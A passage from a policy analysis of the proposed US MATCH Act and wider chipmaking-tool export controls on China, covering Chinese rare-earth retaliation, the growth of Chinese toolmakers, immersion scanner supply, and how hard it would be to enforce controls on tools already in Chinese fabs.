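| US ownership rule, 29 September 2025 | Rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| US remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat only, as of early December | – |

China did not always link its measures to the earlier ones, and it must have been preparing some of them for months. Still, Chinese mineral controls followed four of the six earlier measures within ten days.

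The MATCH Act would work more slowly than these rules. If Trump signed it on 20 December, allies' 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, or in August with the full extension. China would gain more by using that time to threaten the Netherlands and Japan than by imposing its harshest measures at once. It also has to limit how often it cuts off rare earths, because each cut-off gives other countries a stronger reason to build mines and refineries.

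China would likely take some formal countermeasure in the months after the bill became law (perhaps a three in four chance). The chance that it would bring back its ban on mineral exports to the United States is closer to one in three. China seems unlikely to halt rare earth exports broadly for two months or more (around one in ten), because that would end the truce and expose it to large tariffs. These odds are guesses based on a handful of cases. A much broader rule covering all 300 mm equipment would raise them.

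### How large would the cost be, and who would pay?

Even the unlikely case matters, because it would cost so much more than the others. Carmaking gives a rough idea:

1. Factories outside China make about 60 million vehicles a year, or 10 million in two months.
2. If a shortage of magnets stopped 5% of that output, they would make 500,000 fewer vehicles.
3. At $27,000 each, the average implied by AlixPartners' estimate for the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers would lose $13.5 billion of revenue.

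Carmakers could make up some of the lost output later, but the estimate leaves out every other industry that uses the magnets. About a sixth of these vehicles come from American factories, so the United States would lose roughly $2.3 billion and other countries $11.2 billion.

| Chinese measure | Rough cost | Who would pay most |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on selected firms, as in August 2026 | Probably under $1 billion | United States |
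| One-year ban on gallium and germanium for the US | Up to $3.4 billion | United States |
| Block on one supplier, as with Nexperia | About $1 billion for Honda alone | Japanese and European carmakers, and their plants in North America |
| Two-month shortage of rare-earth magnets | About $13.5 billion of car sales | Allies and other carmaking countries |

In the middle case above, the controls would cost ASML €2.7 billion a year in revenue. A rare-earth stoppage could cost more in two months than ASML would lose in four years.

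China can choose which countries its retaliation hurts most. Its minerals ban targets the United States, while its rare-earth licences apply to every country and let officials favour one buyer over another. CSIS expects retaliation to hit European technology and consumer-goods companies as well as American ones, and considers the Netherlands exposed because Dutch manufacturers need Chinese materials. China might spare allies that resisted the American deadline and delay licences for those that met it. A Dutch government that adopted matching controls would then face Chinese pressure as well as ASML's losses, and it would have no ownership rule of its own to trade for relief.

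## Would wider controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Chinese retaliation could end with the next truce, but customers that foreign toolmakers lose to Chinese rivals may never come back. Zhang reported that ASML warned in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competition. It probably would, but the size of the effect is much less certain, because China began trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls, and its toolmakers already have more orders than they can easily fill.

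### How a ban helps local toolmakers

A fab takes a risk when it buys from an unproven toolmaker. A machine that etches slightly unevenly can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps, and the fab may need months of test runs to find the fault. So fabs prefer machines they know, and the new toolmaker gets neither the revenue nor the production data it needs to improve. If a ban removes the foreign machine, the fab has to buy the local one or go without.

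An example with assumed numbers shows when a ban would change the fab's decision:

1. A foreign etching tool costs $6 million. A Chinese one costs 25% less, which saves $1.5 million.
2. Either tool processes 100,000 wafers a year for five years, and a finished wafer is worth $2,000.
3. If the Chinese tool ruins an extra 0.5% of wafers, the fab loses 500 wafers, or $1 million, a year. Over five years it loses $5 million to save $1.5 million.

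A ban matters most when the Chinese tool is worse but still usable. The fab would break even if the Chinese tool ruined an extra 0.15% of wafers, and if it ruined fewer than that, the fab would buy it without a ban. If the tool ruined a third of the wafers, a ban would do little for its maker, because hardly any fab could make money with it.

Many mature-node tools are in this middle range, because wider features tolerate more error. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, gives purchasing data for three Chinese chipmakers that show the pattern:

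| Chipmaker | Main products | Period | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Advanced flash memory | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong | Mostly mature-node chips | January–October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA | Older power and analogue chips | January–October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the node, because the YMTC figures are a year older and GTA, which is state-controlled, may buy Chinese tools for political reasons. But the differences are large, and the order is the same for both kinds of tool.

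### How much of the market Chinese toolmakers have won

Estimates of the localisation rate, the share of China's tool purchases that Chinese toolmakers supply, differ widely. For 2023, CSIS calculated 9.6%, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. MIR, another research firm, found that the rate for wafer-processing tools rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, according to a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report.

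Some reports give a much higher figure of 35%. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, explains that Chinese toolmakers had about 23% of the market by value in 2025 but 35% of installed machines, up from 25% a year earlier. The 35% probably covers only machines installed during 2025, as Wang (2026) describes it in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, rather than every machine in Chinese fabs. If the total number of machines grew by 20% that year, Chinese companies would have had to supply 85% of the new ones to raise their share of the total from 25% to 35%. The 23% and 35% shares together imply that the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one, partly because China still buys its most expensive machines, the scanners, from abroad.

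CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* treats what seem to be the same figures as market shares and concludes that China has beaten its 30% target for 2025, but China had not beaten it by value. The target also applied only to tools for 20–14 nm processes, where Chinese companies are weaker.

Progress varies greatly between types of tool:

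| Tool | Earlier share of Chinese purchases | Recent share of Chinese purchases | Share of world market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 10% (2021) | 37% (2025) | 10.2%, including cleaning |
| Cleaning | 23% (2021) | 30% (2025) | Included above |
| Deposition | 8.5% (2020) | About 40% (2025) | 9.8% |
| Inspection and measurement | Very small (2022) | Under 25% (early 2026) | – |
| Lithography | None (2023) | About 0.5% (2025, estimated below) | 0.2% |

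The world shares come from *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and can be used to check the other numbers. China bought about 37% of the world's chipmaking tools in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, their 9.8% of the world deposition market would equal about 26% of Chinese purchases (9.8 ÷ 0.37). The 40% estimate for deposition therefore looks too high, or may count machines rather than their value. The same calculation gives 28% for etching and cleaning together, a little below MIR's figures, and 0.5% for lithography.

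Chinese tools are also moving beyond mature nodes. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has put etching tools into 14 nm production and begun testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese but still needs foreign ones for its most advanced memory.

Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown faster than their profits. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 14–49% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. The two largest jumps in profit came mostly from items unrelated to selling tools.

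### Immersion scanners

Lithography matters most for the MATCH Act, and Chinese companies have repeatedly missed their lithography targets. A 2015 government roadmap called for China to produce immersion scanners before 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's best-known lithography company, was supposed to launch a 28 nm scanner by the end of 2023. Fuller advised caution at the time because earlier promises had led only to demonstration machines. No 28 nm scanner from SMEE is known to have entered mass production since.

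Later reports focus on a newer company, Yuliangsheng, rather than SMEE. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai start-up, which has links to SiCarrier. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion scanners and would build about five that year and around 20 in 2027. Juricic (2026), in *ASML and U.S. chip stocks sink*, adds that the company had gathered engineers from several Chinese firms, including Yuliangsheng. The first machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

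ASML's shares fell 5.8% that day, but a scanner still has to be proven after delivery. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Liu that it is very difficult to build immersion machines that can run around the clock for a year and still be commercially viable. If the new machines work only half as fast as ASML's, at 0.8 million exposures a year each, 20 of them could still support a 7 nm line processing 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month, at 80 exposures per wafer. That is several times the size of Hua Hong's reported project, though yields could be poor.

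SMEE is also still competing. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that the company had shown new wafer-processing scanners and said they were moving into volume production. That claim gives little indication of which node the scanners can produce, and SMEE's older machines were for much coarser features.

### China's own buying rule

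Chinese fabs already have to buy many local tools, whatever the United States does. Modern Diplomacy's *China Mandates 50% Domestic Equipment Rule for Chipmakers to Accelerate Self-Reliance* (2025) reports that chipmakers seeking government approval for new capacity must show that at least half of the equipment will come from Chinese suppliers. Officials generally reject applications that fall short, but make exceptions where supply is limited. The government has never published the rule. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that advanced fabs can get waivers and that China cannot make enough lithography machines to meet the requirement in every category.

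The rule is demanding if officials measure the half by value rather than by number of machines. Suppose that lithography takes a quarter of a fab's tool budget and that all of it goes abroad. Two-thirds of the remaining budget would then have to go to Chinese companies (50 ÷ 75). Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) put the Chinese share on new lines at up to 40% in 2025, so fabs would have to go well beyond their usual practice that year.

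The buying rule makes a ban less important for tools such as etchers and furnaces, because many fabs would have to choose Chinese ones anyway. A ban would still matter because it would cover the other half of the budget and allow no exemptions. One of Reuters' sources said the rule had forced Naura to make faster progress in etching. This is good evidence that a guaranteed market helps Chinese toolmakers. It also means that some of their recent progress comes from Chinese policy and not directly from American controls.

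### Would China do this anyway?

CSIS has published papers on both sides of this question. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen argues that Beijing decided to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 Chinese roadmap called for domestic companies to supply half of the process tools for 90–32 nm by 2020 and to make EUV scanners by 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first large US rule. Allen suggests that by then China's toolmakers could hardly have used more money well, so further controls could do little to speed them up.

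Allen also points to solar cells and electric cars. The United States did not restrict the machines that make solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. Tesla's Shanghai factory trained Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors. Foreign toolmakers gave Chinese chip firms similar help. Before October 2022 they could legally sell parts and advice to Chinese toolmakers, and some did contract research for Chinese fabs. Local engineers can also take apart the foreign machines sold to China.

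This last argument is weaker for the tools the new proposals would restrict. Chinese fabs already own hundreds of immersion scanners and thousands of older etching and deposition machines, which engineers could still study if sales ended. Ending sales would only deny them newer models. Chinese engineers can also get parts elsewhere. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine with components from older ASML machines bought second-hand.

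Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell take the opposite view in the CSIS paper on localisation. They accept that the government's ambitions predate the controls, but stress that Chinese customers were slow to go along. For decades officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies were reluctant because foreign chips generally performed better. The controls gave them their own reason to buy Chinese, since they could now lose access to the best foreign chips. The paper describes similar reluctance over chipmaking tools, where weak customer demand kept the Chinese share low through 2021 despite years of state support. The record supports the paper on this point, since the localisation rate for wafer-processing tools was still only 10% in 2021, six years after the roadmap.

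The history of state funding also suggests that American restrictions changed Chinese policy. China's first national chip fund, set up in 2014, gave only 2.7% of its money directly to toolmakers, according to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023). The second fund gave them much more. In August 2020, a year after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, Beijing introduced new tax breaks for chip equipment companies. A third fund began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Beijing had wanted Chinese-made tools all along, but it increased its financial support for them after the restrictions began.

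*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, another CSIS report, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, goes further and says that American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American tools. It recommends limiting further unilateral controls. Applied Materials, which would benefit from such limits, helped to fund the report. The report's argument also mainly concerns rules that bind only American companies, which leave Chinese fabs free to switch to Japanese machines. If allies joined the controls, as the MATCH Act intends, the rules would be fairer to American companies, but Chinese fabs would lose that option and more of their demand would go to Chinese toolmakers.

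ASML also has an interest in this argument, but its warning fits Fouquet's view that Chinese lithography companies lack motivation. That no longer describes the state well, since it is paying for several scanner projects, but it may still describe the fabs. As long as SMIC can buy a proven ASML scanner, it has little reason to give valuable production time to a Chinese one.

Allen concludes that no change in American policy will persuade China to give up its efforts, and that "half measures" bring most of the drawbacks of controls for few of the benefits. He is convincing about the Chinese government's goal but less so about the pace of Chinese toolmaking. Chinese buyers still spent about $38 billion on foreign tools in 2025, at a localisation rate of 23%. Wider controls would put pressure on many purchases that earlier rules did not restrict.

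### Separating the controls from Chinese policy

If controls were the main cause of Chinese progress, growth should have jumped after the first large rule in October 2022. The annual reports of Naura and AMEC, which specialises in etching, show no clear jump:

| Revenue growth | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 49% | 60% | 52% | 50% | 35% |
| AMEC | 17% | 37% | 52% | 32% | 45% |

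Their combined revenue grew by about 48% a year in the three years to 2022 and about 42% a year in the next two. Some slowing is normal as companies get bigger. CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers also grew very quickly before the controls and slightly more slowly afterwards. In deposition, the Chinese share of foundries' purchases rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, and nearly all of that period came before the October rule.

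However, fabs can react to controls before they take effect. In 2019, before any major US control applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, with more than 800 people working on it full-time. In a comparison of the years before and after 2022, such work looks unrelated to controls. Stockpiling, by contrast, delays the effect of controls. Chinese fabs rushed to buy foreign tools in 2023 and 2024, which held down Chinese toolmakers' share when the controls should have raised it.

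Comparing controlled and uncontrolled tools avoids some of these problems. US rules mostly don't cover the machines that cut, package and test finished chips. The localisation rate for those machines rose from 19% in 2021 to 36% in 2025, according to MIR, nearly as large a proportional increase as for wafer-processing tools. That suggests controls were not the main cause of rising localisation. But in 2025 Chinese companies gained world market share in fabrication tools and lost it in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tool, according to CSET.

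American companies lead in etching and Japanese ones in cleaning, so Chinese fabs had more reason to fear losing their etching suppliers. The Chinese share rose by 27 percentage points in etching and only 7 in cleaning, which fits the view that controls speed up substitution. But lithography has had the tightest controls, and Chinese companies have made the least commercial progress there. Controls seem to help local toolmakers when the technology is within their reach, which is why mature-node tools are a riskier target than EUV scanners.

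Market conditions can explain some of the recent growth. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* attributes much of the demand in 2026 to new memory fabs at CXMT and YMTC, which AI has made profitable. A worldwide shortage of tools has also pushed Chinese fabs towards local suppliers.

### The 2007 China rule

The best statistical evidence comes from an older American control. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS first proposed to restrict 77 categories of product and then dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. In simplified form, they estimated:

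outcome = β × (restricted × after 2007) + firm effect + county-and-year effect + other controls

The bracket equals 1 for an affected firm from 2007 onwards and 0 otherwise. β measures how much more an outcome changed at affected firms than at comparison firms. For example, if patents rose from 10 to 18 at affected firms and from 10 to 14 at comparison firms, β would be 4. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, and the county-and-year effect removes the influence of local booms and policies.

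Affected firms imported far less of the restricted goods from the United States, and imports from other countries did not make up the difference. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison firms. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded most strongly, with a 361% rise in their patent applications in the same technologies. These suppliers are the closest equivalent to toolmakers, because they sell what the affected firms can no longer easily import.

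The design is careful, but β may include the effect of China's 2006 science plan as well as that of the restrictions. BIS kept products on the list mainly because of their military importance, and the plan had just launched large programmes for strategic technologies, including semiconductors, so it may have given more money to the restricted technologies than to the dropped ones. County-and-year effects would not remove this bias, because two firms in the same county could work on different technologies. The 361% increase also starts from a low base, and a patent application does not show that a firm can build a machine reliable enough for a fab to use. Liu and colleagues show convincingly that restrictions can make Chinese firms try harder, but not that the firms will succeed with something as difficult as a scanner.

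Under entity-based controls, by contrast, Chinese companies that used to invent jointly with Americans produced fewer patents after Washington put them on the Entity List. Losing foreign knowledge can reduce innovation more than a protected market increases it. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that US controls also led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. Because the effects spread beyond the official targets, it is harder to find an unaffected group for comparison.

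### Can a control be too strict?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues. In the model, very strict controls can backfire because the rival country innovates faster, while very lenient ones let it keep getting around the rules. Controls work best when enforcement is carefully calibrated and compliance costs are manageable.

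Whether a middle course is best depends on how strict controls must be before the rival responds. A simpler example, separate from the model by Yoon and colleagues, shows why. Suppose that foreign tools give China 100 units of chipmaking capability without controls and none under a total ban, and that a total ban would eventually lead Chinese toolmakers to provide an extra 80 units. Let s be the strictness of the control, from 0 (no controls) to 1 (a total ban). If Chinese toolmakers respond mostly to the strictest controls, their extra contribution might be 80s². If they respond strongly even to mild controls, it might be 80√s.

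| Strictness | From foreign tools | Total if the response comes late (80s²) | Total if the response comes early (80√s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 107 |
| 1 (total ban) | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A partial control holds China back most if China responds late, as in the model by Yoon and colleagues. But if China responds early, a partial control is worse than none, which is Allen's argument against half measures.

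China's government reacted early, after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, so stricter controls would probably change its plans little. Most Chinese mature-node fabs have reacted late and still buy most of their tools abroad. Wider mature-node controls would mainly affect these fabs, so the late-response column is the better guide here.

### How much would each proposal add?

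The MATCH Act would reserve a large market for Chinese immersion scanners. ASML's sales at risk in the worked example above, about €4.6 billion a year, are more than Naura's entire revenue in 2024. For the first few years, though, Chinese companies could not supply enough machines. Suppose that China would otherwise import 65 immersion scanners a year, and that a ban began in 2027:

1. Without the ban, Chinese production is 20 scanners in 2027 and rises by 10 a year.
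2. With the ban, it also starts at 20 but rises by 20 a year.
3. The ban therefore adds 10 more Chinese scanners with each year that passes. It takes six and a half years for this to make up for the 65 lost imports.

Under a ban, China's annual supply of new scanners would stay below its no-ban level until about 2034, or until 2030 if the ban led Chinese production to rise by 30 scanners a year instead. These dates are only a rough guide, because they assume that Chinese scanners work as well as ASML's and that imports would have stayed level without a ban. A ban could therefore speed up Chinese toolmaking and still leave Chinese fabs with fewer scanners for years. The United States would have to weigh the value of that delay against the competition ASML would face in other countries once Chinese scanners are competitive.

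The House committee's 300 mm rule would give Chinese toolmakers a bigger boost, because it covers machines they can already make. If they won a quarter of the $38 billion China spends on foreign tools, their sales of about $11 billion would rise by more than 80%.

Wider controls could not speed up Chinese toolmaking in the short term. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that Chinese toolmakers already have record orders, and that late deliveries of components could delay the revenue. So a ban in the next year or so would mostly add to their backlog. It would help them more later, when the memory boom fades and they would otherwise lose customers.

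Reliance on foreign components also limits Chinese toolmakers. SMEE says more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-processing systems are Chinese, but a scanner cannot ship without the rest, which may include some of the hardest to make. Since October 2022 Chinese toolmakers have been unable to get many American parts legally, and the MATCH Act would press allies to cut off theirs. Losing those parts would slow the same companies that the act's ban on scanners would help. In time, though, restrictions on parts could also create a protected market for Chinese component makers. Naura, for example, has already developed its own electrostatic chucks.

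## Can controls be enforced on tools already installed in China?

A ban on new sales would leave Chinese fabs with every machine they have already bought. To limit how the fabs use those machines, the United States and its allies would have to check where the machines are and what they make, or stop companies from repairing them. Spare parts are probably the easiest to control, because many still have to cross a border.

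### How many tools there are

The most quoted figure for ASML's machines in China, 1,400, comes from an interview with Shen Bo, the company's China president, in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Shen expected the total to reach nearly 1,400 by the end of that year, including metrology machines, which measure wafers rather than print on them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* notes that ASML does not publish the split between lithography and metrology machines. The 600 in that headline was a mistranslation of ASML's target for yearly production worldwide.

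The total has grown since then. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and 59% of them, or about 247, went to China. Assuming China received another 300 across 2025 and 2026, ASML's total there is now around 1,950, plus any new metrology machines. Few will have been retired, since ASML says that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

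Immersion scanners are easier to count. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) cites an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that China received about 343 of them between 2012 and early 2026. Of these, 270 were the NXT:1980i, the model that Chinese fabs can use for 7 nm chips. About 179 of the 270 arrived in 2024 and 2025, so most are nearly new. Nobody outside the industry knows how many immersion scanners are running, but *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger @lithos_graphein, puts the number at 350. With this year's deliveries, the total is probably close to 400.

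Other kinds of tools are far more numerous. The four largest toolmakers apart from ASML earned about $27 billion in revenue from China in 2024. If four-fifths of that came from machines with an average price of $7 million, they sold about 3,000 machines that year. If they sold five times that many over the past decade, China has about 15,000 of their machines, not counting those from smaller companies.

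| What regulators would have to watch | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Immersion scanners in China | 400 |
| All ASML machines in China | 2,000 |
| Machines from the other four large toolmakers | 15,000 |
| Large fabs in China, operating or under construction in late 2023 (TrendForce) | 66 |
| Restricted chipmakers and laboratories that the House committee names as examples | 12 |

Current rules mainly cover the last group and a few similar companies. A mature-node control that still applied to tools after delivery would have to cover most of the 66 fabs, and more have opened since TrendForce counted them.

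Machines are also resold. ASML resold 38 used lithography systems in 2024, and brokers, leasing companies and fabs closing old lines sell many more tools of every kind. A toolmaker may learn of a resale only when the new owner asks for a part.

### How tools reach restricted fabs

The simplest form of diversion is the wafer bridge, which doesn't require moving a tool. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes one at SMIC, an automated overhead track between a building under US restrictions and one that is free to import most equipment. It also reports that unrestricted companies were building across the street from restricted ones. Other tools go to a warehouse first, and from there they could go to any fab.

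A new company can also buy tools on behalf of a restricted one. Patel and colleagues estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. The United States restricted several of these fabs in December 2024, after they had received much of the equipment.

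Ownership rules cover only some of these companies. An investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen owns three restricted chipmakers, PXW, SwaySure and PST, according to the House committee. Washington restricted PXW in 2022 and the other two only in 2024. The suspended 50% rule would not have covered the other two before then, because PXW did not own them. State-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, which means many Chinese fabs have some branch of the state as a common owner.

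This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Satellite images can show that two fabs are neighbours but not what passes between them. The House committee did not look for illegal conduct and does not accuse any toolmaker of it.

A tool can also become more capable after delivery. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reports that Chinese fabs have upgraded legally imported scanners to make more advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that can reconfigure a scanner for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to write their own. A fab can change its declared node without changing its process. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT relabelled its memory process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, just above the 18 nm threshold.

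Finally, a buyer could import a machine in pieces through several countries. AEI considers this a real risk, but assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one. A scanner's alignment depends on thousands of adjustments that ASML makes at the factory and repeats during installation. Importing parts this way is more practical for simpler tools and for supplying spares for existing machines.

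### Who would do the checking?

BIS received about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Its staff of somewhat more than 500 covers every controlled product and country. BIS handled about 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023 and carried out around 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. It has roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, only a few of them in mainland China and Hong Kong.

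How much a mature-node control would add to this workload depends mainly on what would need a licence. The committee's records for SMIC suggest a modest increase:

1. One toolmaker filed 196 applications for SMIC and its affiliates in four years, and another filed 66 in slightly less time. Together that is about 67 a year.
2. If all five toolmakers applied at the same average rate, there would be about 170 a year.
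3. If China's other mature-node fabs buy five times as much as SMIC, they would add about 850 a year, or 2% of the BIS total.

BIS's forecast for foreign-owned fabs implies a much larger increase in workload. When it withdrew the standing permissions of three sites in China, it expected 1,000 extra applications a year, or about 330 per site. At that rate, 50 mature-node fabs would generate about 16,500 applications a year and raise the total workload by 43%. If each application took officials ten hours, BIS and the other departments that review licences would need about 95 more full-time staff.

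The two estimates count different things. SMIC's figures cover two suppliers, one of which usually put many affiliates on the same form. The forecast for the foreign-owned fabs covers everything previously supplied without individual licences, including spare parts. The workload from a control on new machines would therefore be closer to the low estimate, while adding parts and servicing would bring it closer to the high one. A presumption of denial would reduce the workload, because few companies apply for a licence they expect officials to refuse.

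BIS approved 149 of the 262 SMIC applications, refused 27, and returned 45 without a decision. The other 41 were still pending when the committee reviewed them. A permissive policy from 2020 explains many of the approvals, but the pending cases suggest that even one customer can produce a backlog.

Inspections would need fewer people. If BIS visited each of the 50 fabs twice a year, and each visit took two inspectors two weeks, including travel and the report, the work would take 400 person-weeks a year, or about nine full-time inspectors. BIS could afford them, but American officials can visit a Chinese company only if China's commerce ministry agrees, and ministry staff normally come along. Since October 2022, BIS has threatened to restrict companies whose government blocks a check for more than 60 days. China became more cooperative afterwards, but threatening to withhold tools is less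 effective once a ban has cut the company off from them.

Even an inspector allowed into a fab would have trouble telling which chips it was making, because a scanner looks the same whether it is printing car chips or AI chips. The inspector would have to examine masks, production records or wafers, and a fab with a few weeks' notice could remove the most revealing ones.

The House committee would require toolmakers to carry out routine inspections as a condition of sale. Their engineers know the machines and are often on site, so they could notice far more than a visiting official. But toolmakers would be policing their own customers, and most of their local staff would be Chinese citizens whom Beijing could punish for reporting to Washington.

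Allied agencies have a narrower job. The Dutch government would mainly have to supervise one exporter of immersion scanners, a company that would otherwise ship about 65 of them a year to China. Japan would have to watch many more companies, because its firms make coating, etching and cleaning machines as well as their components. Neither country has an equivalent of the American officers stationed abroad, so both depend heavily on company records, their own customs checks and American intelligence.

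### What a ban at the border can do

A country-wide ban avoids most of these difficulties for new machines, because officials only have to identify the machine. AEI adds that they no longer have to prove the seller knew of an improper use. An immersion scanner is also hard to hide, because it weighs tens of tonnes, travels in many crates and needs the maker's engineers to install it.

Such a ban would be harder to apply to etching and deposition tools, because exporters ship thousands of them a year from several countries and a customs officer may not be able to tell a controlled model from an uncontrolled one. The committee's 300 mm rule would make controlled models easier to identify by using wafer size as the test. Smugglers could still send a machine to a company in a country such as Malaysia and then forward it to China, so enforcement would depend on countries that have no chipmaking-tool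 controls of their own.

Once a machine is in China, foreign customs officers can no longer intercept it. A ban would not apply to the 343 immersion scanners already delivered, but it would give their owners more reason to divert them. If an advanced fab could no longer buy a scanner abroad, it would pay more for one from a display-driver fab elsewhere in China. The sale would fall entirely under Chinese law, and the Chinese government would probably welcome it.

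### Could toolmakers track the machines?

To deal with such transfers, the House committee wants BIS to require location tracking in "appropriate" tools. Toolmakers would continually check where their machines are and report suspected violations.

Governments do need better information. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that an EUV scanner could be operating in China, which the company denied. EUV scanners are among the largest and most closely supervised machines in the industry. If the US government and ASML could disagree about whether one was in China, they would have much less chance of accounting for 15,000 smaller tools.

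Satellite positioning works poorly for tracking a machine inside a fab because of the steel roof. Another method is to measure how long the machine takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond in the round trip means the machine could be up to 100 km farther from the server. This could reveal that a scanner had moved from Shanghai to Shenzhen, but not across the street. A motion sensor could record a shorter move, since the owner would have to disconnect the scanner and lift it out.

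Location data would still not reveal a wafer bridge, because the wafers move while the machine stays in place. A scanner's own records would be more useful because they show how many times it exposes each wafer and how precisely it lines up the layers, which together would give a good indication of multi-patterning. But fabs regard this data as a trade secret, and the owner has physical control of the machine and time to tamper with the records.

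Beijing would also object. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which the company denied. Chinese fabs would probably refuse to add trackers to tools they already own unless they got something in return. The toolmaker could agree to keep servicing the tools only if the fabs provided location reports, so the method works best if foreign companies still maintain the tools.

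### What service engineers do

Scanners need constant servicing. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. According to AEI, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site. In 2023, ASML had 16 offices, 12 warehouses, a repair centre and more than 1,600 employees in China, though some of the employees developed products. Shen told TMTPost that customers often phone at two or three in the morning, because every minute a machine stands idle costs them money.

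The light source contains some of the parts that wear out fastest. It makes ultraviolet pulses by sending electric discharges through a gas mixture that includes argon and fluorine. The discharges slowly erode the electrodes, and in the end an engineer has to replace the whole chamber. A rough calculation shows how often:

1. A modern source fires up to 6,000 pulses a second.
2. If it fires for a third of the year, it makes about 63 billion pulses.
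3. If a chamber lasts for 60 billion pulses, the scanner needs about one new chamber a year.

China's 400 immersion scanners would then need about 400 chambers a year. Cymer and Gigaphoton supply most of them, and the Chinese company RSLaser is trying to make replacements. Other parts last longer but are harder to copy. They include the lens, the hood that holds water beneath it, and the table that keeps the wafer flat to within nanometres.

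The gases used in etching and deposition machines wear away the inside of the process chamber, so fabs regularly replace the linings, seals and ceramic rings, as well as pumps and valves. These parts are simpler than a scanner's optics. ChinaTalk says unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many tool parts, sometimes made from leaked designs.

### Would the tools stop working?

The predictions differ widely. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the toughest possible US rule, covering both sales and servicing, would leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the advanced tools would stop working within a year.

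ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) reported in November that he had told a forum, in front of a US under secretary of state, that the machines would keep running if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over. This account is second-hand, and Fouquet has a commercial reason to argue against a ban. But ChinaTalk gives good reason to think he is at least partly right. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers in China, and many more work for local subcontractors. They could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer, probably at a higher salary.

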